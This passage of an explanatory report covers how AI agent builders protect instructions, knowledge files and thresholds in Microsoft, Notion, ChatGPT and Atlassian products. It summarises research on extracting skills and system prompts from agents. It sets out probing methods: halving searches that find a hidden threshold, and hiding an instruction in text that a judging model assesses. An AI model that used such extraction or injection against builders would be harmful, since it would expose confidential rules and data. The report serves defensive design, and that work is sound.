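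One skill out of six, in a single run, is weak evidence that SEEK is the stronger attacker. With the policy in place, its average score was 0.487, lower than the 0.563 for the simpler 20-round attack. But both scores show that agents still disclosed a lot despite the policy. An extraction counted only if it scored 0.7 or above, so an agent could disclose much of a skill without failing the test. These partial disclosures helped SEEK ask for the rest, and a defence that judges each conversation separately could easily miss a pattern that spans several.

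### Filters and narrower interfaces

A builder can also put checks around the model. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to screen requests before they reached the agent. It blocked all 120 of their attacks and none of 120 harmless requests about the same skill. However, the researchers had prepared the attacks in advance and didn't change them in response to a refusal. A real user who gets refused will probably rephrase the question.

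They also built a filter that compares each answer with the protected skill, word by word and with a judging model. On the original attacks, it stopped every exact copy and blocked no harmless answers. They then tested it on answers that kept the skill's content but changed its form, and concluded that it was too permissive.

The filter in this last test should block any answer that the judging model scores at 0.60 or higher, yet in the published results, the answers it supposedly let through averaged above 0.90 in almost every setting. Either the filter or the table is not as described, so the result doesn't show how well such a filter handles reworded text.

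Some of the strongest results came from giving the agent less to reveal. ClawBio, another of the science platforms, can run in two ways. In the first, the agent can read the project's files, and each of the three attacks in the main comparison extracted all six tested skills. In the second, the agent can only call a fixed function that runs the skills, and it sees short task descriptions instead of the skill files. The same attacks extracted nothing from this version, and Gui and colleagues report that the agent still did its normal work. They don't report testing SEEK against it. This design makes the agent less flexible, so it suits skills with a fixed sequence of steps.

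Disabling the code tool in custom GPTs worked for a similar reason. None of the 154 GPTs without it leaked an original file, and their builders didn't have to find the right wording for a prohibition. Disabling the tool has no downside for agents that don't need to run code.

### Whether OWASP's advice still holds

OWASP's guidance does not treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control, and it advises builders to keep sensitive items such as database passwords and keys for other software out of it. Serpa and colleagues go further and advise leaving out anything builders would not want users to see. They also advise enforcing important rules outside the model.

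Fifty models kept their codes, and GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 withstood a persistent attacker, so a builder might reasonably object to this advice and think that a firm instruction is now enough. That seems fair for material that would be merely awkward to lose, such as carefully worded instructions that a colleague might copy, since a secrecy instruction takes almost no effort to add.

Such secrecy would be a poor way to protect a password or a client's medical details, because it depends on which model runs the agent, and newer versions aren't always better. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all revealed it. A firm that moved its agent from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could have lost its protection without changing the instructions, and Carla would have had no warning that the pay guidelines were now easier to extract.

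## How products and their builders handle the conflict

Carla can also control who may use the assistant and what the model receives, and neither depends on how well a model keeps secrets. How much control she has varies by product. In some, Ana can read an agent's instructions by opening its settings page, while in others she would have to get them out of the model. These were the rules of several widely used products in 2026:

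| Product | Whose rights apply to the data | Who can read the instructions | Who can get the knowledge files or their content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Builder, referenced files | The user's | People who manage the agent; sharing lets others only use it | People with their own access to each file |
| Microsoft Agent Builder, embedded files | None; the agent holds a copy | As above | Everyone who can use the agent can get the content |
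| SharePoint agents | The user's | At least everyone who can edit the agent | People with their own access to each file |
| SharePoint skills | The user's | People with access to the skill file | People with their own access to each file |
| Notion Custom Agents | The agent's own | Everyone who can use the agent | Everyone who can use the agent can get the content |
| Atlassian Rovo | The user's | Everyone who can use the agent, as of May | People with their own access to each source |
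| ChatGPT custom GPTs | None for uploaded files; the GPT holds a copy | People with permission to view or edit the settings | Potentially everyone who can chat with the GPT |
| ChatGPT plugins | Those of each app connection | Anyone who receives the plugin as a ZIP file; unclear for others | The same, for files inside the plugin |

The table covers what each product shows people openly. A user who can't open the instructions may still be able to extract them by asking.

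### Referenced and embedded files in Agent Builder

Employees can use Agent Builder, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to make an agent by describing what it should do. They can reference up to 100 files in SharePoint and embed up to 20 files uploaded from a computer.

A referenced file keeps its access control list and its sensitivity label. If Carla references the staff handbook and the pay guidelines, the assistant can use both when she asks about a raise, but only the handbook when Ana asks. Carla could miss this because the assistant uses her rights when she tests it. Microsoft's *Share an AI agent in OneDrive*, which covers a similar kind of agent, advises builders to test the shared link with another account.

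Agent Builder can also give users access to the missing files. According to Microsoft's *Share and manage agents*, a builder who shares an agent with specific people or groups can share its SharePoint files and folders with them in the same step. The builder chooses which ones, so Carla could share the handbook and leave out the guidelines. Builders can share only files they have the right to share, and this step never shares a whole site. If Carla includes the guidelines, Ana can open them in SharePoint without using the assistant.

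If Carla then removes Ana from the agent, Ana can still open the guidelines until somebody removes her from the file itself. Microsoft also tells builders to share an agent again after they update it, which shares the files again. Carla could therefore remove Ana's access to the file in SharePoint, then unintentionally restore it a month later when she corrects a typo in the agent and shares it again.

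Embedding a file has the opposite effect, because the original's access control list doesn't apply to the agent's copy. Microsoft warns that anyone with access to the agent can get the information in the file. Information Barriers, a feature companies use to keep certain groups of employees from sharing information, doesn't cover embedded files either.

Agent Builder does carry over the files' sensitivity labels, which can bar people from the agent. It gives all the embedded content a single label, which is the highest-ranking label on any of the files, or the company's default label if that ranks higher. A label can determine who has extract rights, which allow a person to copy content out of a file. Only people with extract rights under the agent's label can use the agent.

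Suppose Carla embeds the handbook, labelled General, and the pay guidelines, labelled Confidential. Ana has extract rights only for General files. The embedded content becomes Confidential, so Ana can see that the assistant exists and read its description, but she can't install it or ask it even about parental leave. If neither file had a label and the firm had no default label, Ana could install the assistant and ask it what the pay guidelines say.

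This is a good safeguard because software checks Ana's clearance before the model reads anything for her. But it doesn't resolve Carla's conflict, because the label limits the assistant to people who are already allowed to copy the guidelines. The check also covers only the embedded files. A builder can't label the agent itself, so confidential text that Carla types into the instructions doesn't trigger the check.

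Answers also get a label, which is the highest-ranking one among the agent's sources. An answer about parental leave from Carla's assistant would apparently be labeled Confidential even if it came entirely from the handbook. Costa and colleagues' strict scheme has the same drawback.

Some protected files don't work as embedded files, and Agent Builder doesn't always show a warning. If a file has double key encryption, which requires a second key that only the customer holds, the upload appears to succeed but the agent never uses the file. The same happens with encrypted files from another organisation. If a file's label lets its author choose the permissions, Agent Builder fails to create the agent and shows no error message. Before relying on the finished assistant, Carla should ask it something that only the guidelines can answer.

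### SharePoint agents and skill files

SharePoint also has its own agents, each stored as a file on a site. According to Microsoft's *Manage agents in SharePoint*, every member of a site can create one, and other members with editing permission can use, change, share or delete it. Since June 2026, site owners no longer have to approve agents. Sharing an agent's file doesn't share the documents the agent uses, so each user needs separate access to those. These rules predate the upgrade Microsoft had scheduled for mid-November.

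The knowledge files are therefore well protected, but the instructions are not. If forty people can edit a site's documents, they can probably all change what its agents do. An altered agent then runs with the access rights of whoever uses it.

SharePoint skills have been available since the spring of 2026. Microsoft's *Extending AI in SharePoint using custom skills* (2026) explains that a skill is a text file in the site's Agent Assets library. It might describe the steps for reviewing an offer letter. SharePoint's AI can choose a skill that fits the question, or the user can ask for it by name. A skill can't run code, connect to outside systems or do anything the user isn't allowed to do.

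A skill file has SharePoint permissions like any other file. Inherited rights therefore apply to the AI's instructions too, and the people who can use a skill are the same people who can open it. Microsoft says administrators can control who creates or uses skills by giving the Agent Assets library separate permissions from the rest of the site. Carla could write the 4% limit into a skill and block Ana from the library, but then the AI couldn't apply the limit when it answers Ana.

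Separate permissions are more useful for preventing changes. By default, anyone who can edit the site can create skills, and the AI may use one when helping a colleague who doesn't know it exists. Carla could let the whole firm read the library but only two people edit it. This has few drawbacks, except that colleagues have to ask when they want a new skill. Methods that nobody else needs could be saved as personal skills, which Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot in SharePoint for September 2026* (2026) describes as available to their creator across sites.

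### Open instructions in Notion

Notion's Custom Agents have their own access rights, and anyone who can use an agent can also view its full settings page. Notion says this page includes the agent's instructions, the pages and databases it can reach, and its tools and triggers. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, written in early 2026 while the product was in beta, lists three levels of access. Even the lowest lets a person use the agent and read its instructions, so a builder can't hide the instructions from the agent's users.

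The knowledge pages are only slightly less open. In Notion's example, a finance team builds an agent called BudgetBot and gives it private pages with budget templates, approval workflows and spending guidelines. Heads of department can't open these pages, but they can ask BudgetBot for anything "from quick summaries to full document content". Notion presents this as the purpose of the design, and it is probably convenient for a budget handbook, but it doesn't keep the pages' wording or rules confidential.

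Removing someone's access to a page doesn't stop them from getting its content through the agent. To prevent that, the finance team would have to remove either BudgetBot's access to the page or the person's access to BudgetBot.

If Carla built her assistant in Notion, she should at least keep the pay guidelines on a private page and out of the instructions. Ana could read a 4% limit in the instructions on the settings page, but she would have to ask the assistant about it if it were kept on a private page. An agent's editors can also read all the chats people have had with it, so if Ana asks about parental leave before she has told anyone that she is pregnant, Carla could find out.

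### ChatGPT's custom GPTs and plugins

OpenAI's custom GPTs separate permission to use an agent from permission to read its settings. *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists three permissions: "Can chat", "Can view settings" and "Can edit". People who reach a GPT through a public link or the store can only chat with it. Within a company, the builder can often choose which permission to grant.

As the large studies of published GPTs showed, closing the settings page doesn't stop people from getting the instructions out of the model.

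The separation will soon lose most of its importance, because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, but workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. OpenAI is moving builders to plugins, which combine skills with connections to other apps. A migration tool can transfer a GPT's instructions and files.

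A plugin's access to outside data depends on how each app connects. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that some apps ask users to sign in with their own accounts, so the plugin inherits their access rights, while others use a connection an administrator set up for the workspace. The plugin can't exceed the connection's permissions, but if everyone shares one connection, those permissions are presumably the same for everyone.

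The text inside a plugin may be easier to get than the text inside a GPT. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), a Peruvian news report on OpenAI's notice to users, says the creator of a migrated plugin can either submit it for publication in OpenAI's directory or download it as a ZIP file and send it to people, who then upload it themselves. Anyone who receives an ordinary ZIP file can read its contents without having to get a model to output them.

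It is less clear what colleagues can read when they install a plugin or skill through their company's workspace. OpenAI's help pages explain who may install and edit one, but not whether installers can read its text. Administrators can read any skill in the workspace because they can download it, according to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*. A builder who relied on the "Can chat" permission should assume that the text becomes readable after migration and remove anything confidential beforehand.

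Access to a GPT doesn't transfer to the plugin that replaces it, so the creator has to share the plugin again. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* adds that a GPT becomes read-only once its creator migrates it. Creators therefore have to remove the confidential parts before migrating, or those parts will stay in the old GPT until it closes.

### Atlassian's Rovo

Rovo is the AI in Atlassian's office software, which includes the task and request tracker Jira. Its agents inherit their users' access rights, according to Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance*. The same rule covers documents that a builder attaches to an agent, since sharing the agent gives nobody additional access to data (*Create and edit Rovo agents*).

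The instructions belong to the agent, so this rule doesn't protect them. In reply to Praveen T K's post about the approval agent in May 2026, another forum member, Arkadiusz Wroblewski, confirmed that Rovo had no way to let people use an agent without letting them read its instructions. Atlassian's permissions guide still described no such setting in August.

Atlassian's *Feature Request*, an entry in the company's public issue tracker, however, describes firms where a central team manages agents for other departments and those departments can't see the current instructions. It proposes that even people with the lowest level of access should be able to read them. Rovo may behave differently depending on how a firm has set it up, but a builder can check in a minute whether colleagues can see an agent's instructions by opening the agent from an ordinary colleague's account.

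### Options for the approval agent

Praveen T K's agent contained thresholds, rules for approving and routing requests, Jira custom field IDs, and details of how it connects to other systems.

The easiest option is to let everyone read everything on this list, and that is probably safe for much of it. A field's identifier shows where Jira stores a value, but it doesn't let anyone change the value. A routing rule is just as harmless unless employees can choose the label that sends their request to a more lenient reviewer. In that case, the firm should restrict who may set the label. Revealing the severity thresholds is riskier, because people could then describe a flaw so that its score falls just below one.

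The equivalent for a knowledge file is to add the users to its access control list. This suits documents that are kept confidential mostly out of habit. But those users can then copy the whole file, including parts the agent never needed.

The owner could instead limit the agent to people who are cleared to read its instructions. Atlassian introduced this option for Rovo agents in February 2026 (*Announcing User Permissions for Rovo Agents*). Rovo doesn't accept groups, so owners have to add people one at a time, even for a large department.

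It is also unclear what those people can do. The announcement lists managers, editors and users, and another Atlassian post defines a user as someone who can interact with the agent. But the August guide says that everyone owners add must be an editor or a manager. If the guide is right, everyone admitted to a restricted agent can rewrite its instructions, which is worse than being able to read them. Either way, the option would suit an agent for Carla and a few managers, but not one that the whole organisation needs.

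Wroblewski suggested splitting the agent into a simplified one for everyone and a restricted one for reviewers. The public agent could explain what a request must contain and point out missing information. A reviewer would then run the restricted agent, which contains the thresholds, and decide. Only reviewers would have access to the thresholds, and a person would see every decision. But the team would have to keep two agents consistent, and a request that used to take a minute would have to wait for a reviewer.

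The two agents also have to stay separate. Rovo lets a main agent call subagents that have their own instructions, but the builder sets up those subagents within the main agent, so the main agent's users could presumably read the subagents' instructions too.

Carla could solve her problem with labels in Agent Builder by putting the handbook in one assistant and the guidelines in another. The Confidential label would then block Ana only from the assistant that covers pay, and Ana could still ask the other one about parental leave.

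A password in the instructions belongs in a vault, a protected store that the surrounding software can read and the model can't. For apps that its customers host, OpenAI similarly advises saving the key as a secret and keeping it out of chats, source code and site content. Moving the password takes a little work, and the builder also has to replace any password that people could already have read. But a vault protects only the password, so a tool that can approve any request will still do so when its key is in a vault. Praveen T K mentions connection details but no passwords, so a vault might not have helped him.

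### A separate service for the decision

For the hidden process that would make the decision, Wroblewski suggested Jira Automation, which runs rules that an administrator has set up, or an app on Forge, Atlassian's platform for custom programs. Praveen T K replied that he would try it. It could work like this:

1. Ana asks the agent to approve request 412.
2. The model calls the decision service with the number 412. The surrounding software adds Ana's identity from her login.
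3. The service checks that Ana may submit this request.
4. It reads the severity score from Jira and compares it with the threshold.
5. It records the decision in Jira and returns "approved" or "needs review".
6. The model tells Ana the result.

The model never receives the threshold, so even if Ana extracted all of the agent's instructions, she would learn only that a service makes the decision.

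The design can also prevent most of the harm from the altered copies that Praveen T K's colleagues made. A Rovo agent has only its user's rights, so if a copy could mark a request as approved, the person running it could have done the same by hand in Jira. Hiding the thresholds would not have stopped them. The owner should therefore first make sure that only the service's account can set the approval status. A copy instructed to approve everything can then only call the service, which gives it the same answer as it gives the original.

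Copies with identical names would still confuse people. Administrators can restrict who creates agents, and Atlassian applies the same restriction to duplicating them, but then everyone else can't build agents at all. A less restrictive option is to rely on the agent directory, which shows each agent's owner by default, and on a badge that marks endorsed agents, though these help only if people check them before choosing an agent.

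### What keeps the service safe

Like Hardy's compiler, the decision service has rights its user lacks, because it can read the threshold and set the approval status. So it too could become a confused deputy, for instance if Ana could give it the number of Ben's request or name a different field to change.

The service may also have far more rights than its job needs. In June 2026, Joe Decker, a customer commenting on Atlassian's *What's New in Rovo Agents*, asked for a way to run automations under a dedicated account, because those made in Atlassian's Studio ran as the person who created them. If an administrator builds the approval rule there, it may run with an administrator's rights. The post also announces an early test of separate accounts for agents, which could eventually let the rule run with fewer rights. Until then, the builder should create the rule from an account that can do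 little else.

With a narrow account, five safeguards do most of the work:

| Safeguard | In the approval service | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | It decides on one kind of request and does nothing else | Somebody using its rights for another task |
| Checked inputs | It accepts only a request number and takes everything else from the login and from Jira | Approval of another person's request, or of an invented score |
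| Small outputs | It returns "approved" or "needs review" | Disclosure of the rule's wording |
| Query limits | It decides each request once, unless the facts change | A quick search for the threshold |
| Logs | It records who asked, about what, when and with what result | Probing that nobody notices |

Checking the inputs matters most. If the service accepted a severity score from the model, Ana could tell the model that the score is 2.0, and the service would approve a serious flaw even though its code worked as intended. She could also find the threshold by trying different scores. Severity scores commonly run from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, so there are 101 possible thresholds, and the halving method that finds a dollar limit in 17 questions would need only seven.

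When the service reads the score from a record that Ana can't edit, she can't choose which values to test, but she can still learn from real cases. If her colleagues remember that a flaw with a score of 3.9 went through and one with 4.1 did not, they know the threshold is between those scores. The service can make finding the threshold take months instead of minutes, but it can't prevent it as long as it gives people accurate decisions.

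Outputs with little detail frustrate honest users, who want to know what to fix. The service could give a reason from a short list unrelated to the threshold, such as a missing description, and refer everything else to a person. Each reason added to the list makes the service more helpful but reveals slightly more about the rule.

Someone also has to write and test the service, and change it whenever the rule changes, whereas anyone can edit a sentence in an agent's instructions. Code can be wrong too, as Meta found when its recovery tool failed to compare two email addresses.

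A more basic difficulty is that ordinary code needs a precise rule. It can compare a score with a threshold, but it can't judge whether an explanation for delaying a repair is convincing. The builder could have the service call a model, give that model the confidential criteria, and convert its output into one of the two permitted answers. Ana would then have no direct way to read the criteria, but the decision would be much less well protected, because she writes the explanation that the model assesses and could word it, or hide an instruction in it, so that the model approves.

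A service that checks raises against Carla's pay guidelines would be harder to protect, because the person asking has to supply the proposed percentage, rather than the service reading it from a record. If the limit is a whole number from 1% to 10%, someone could find it with four questions. Carla could accept only formal proposals from managers about their own staff, which would make the search slow and conspicuous, but Ana could then no longer ask the assistant what raise she might hope for.
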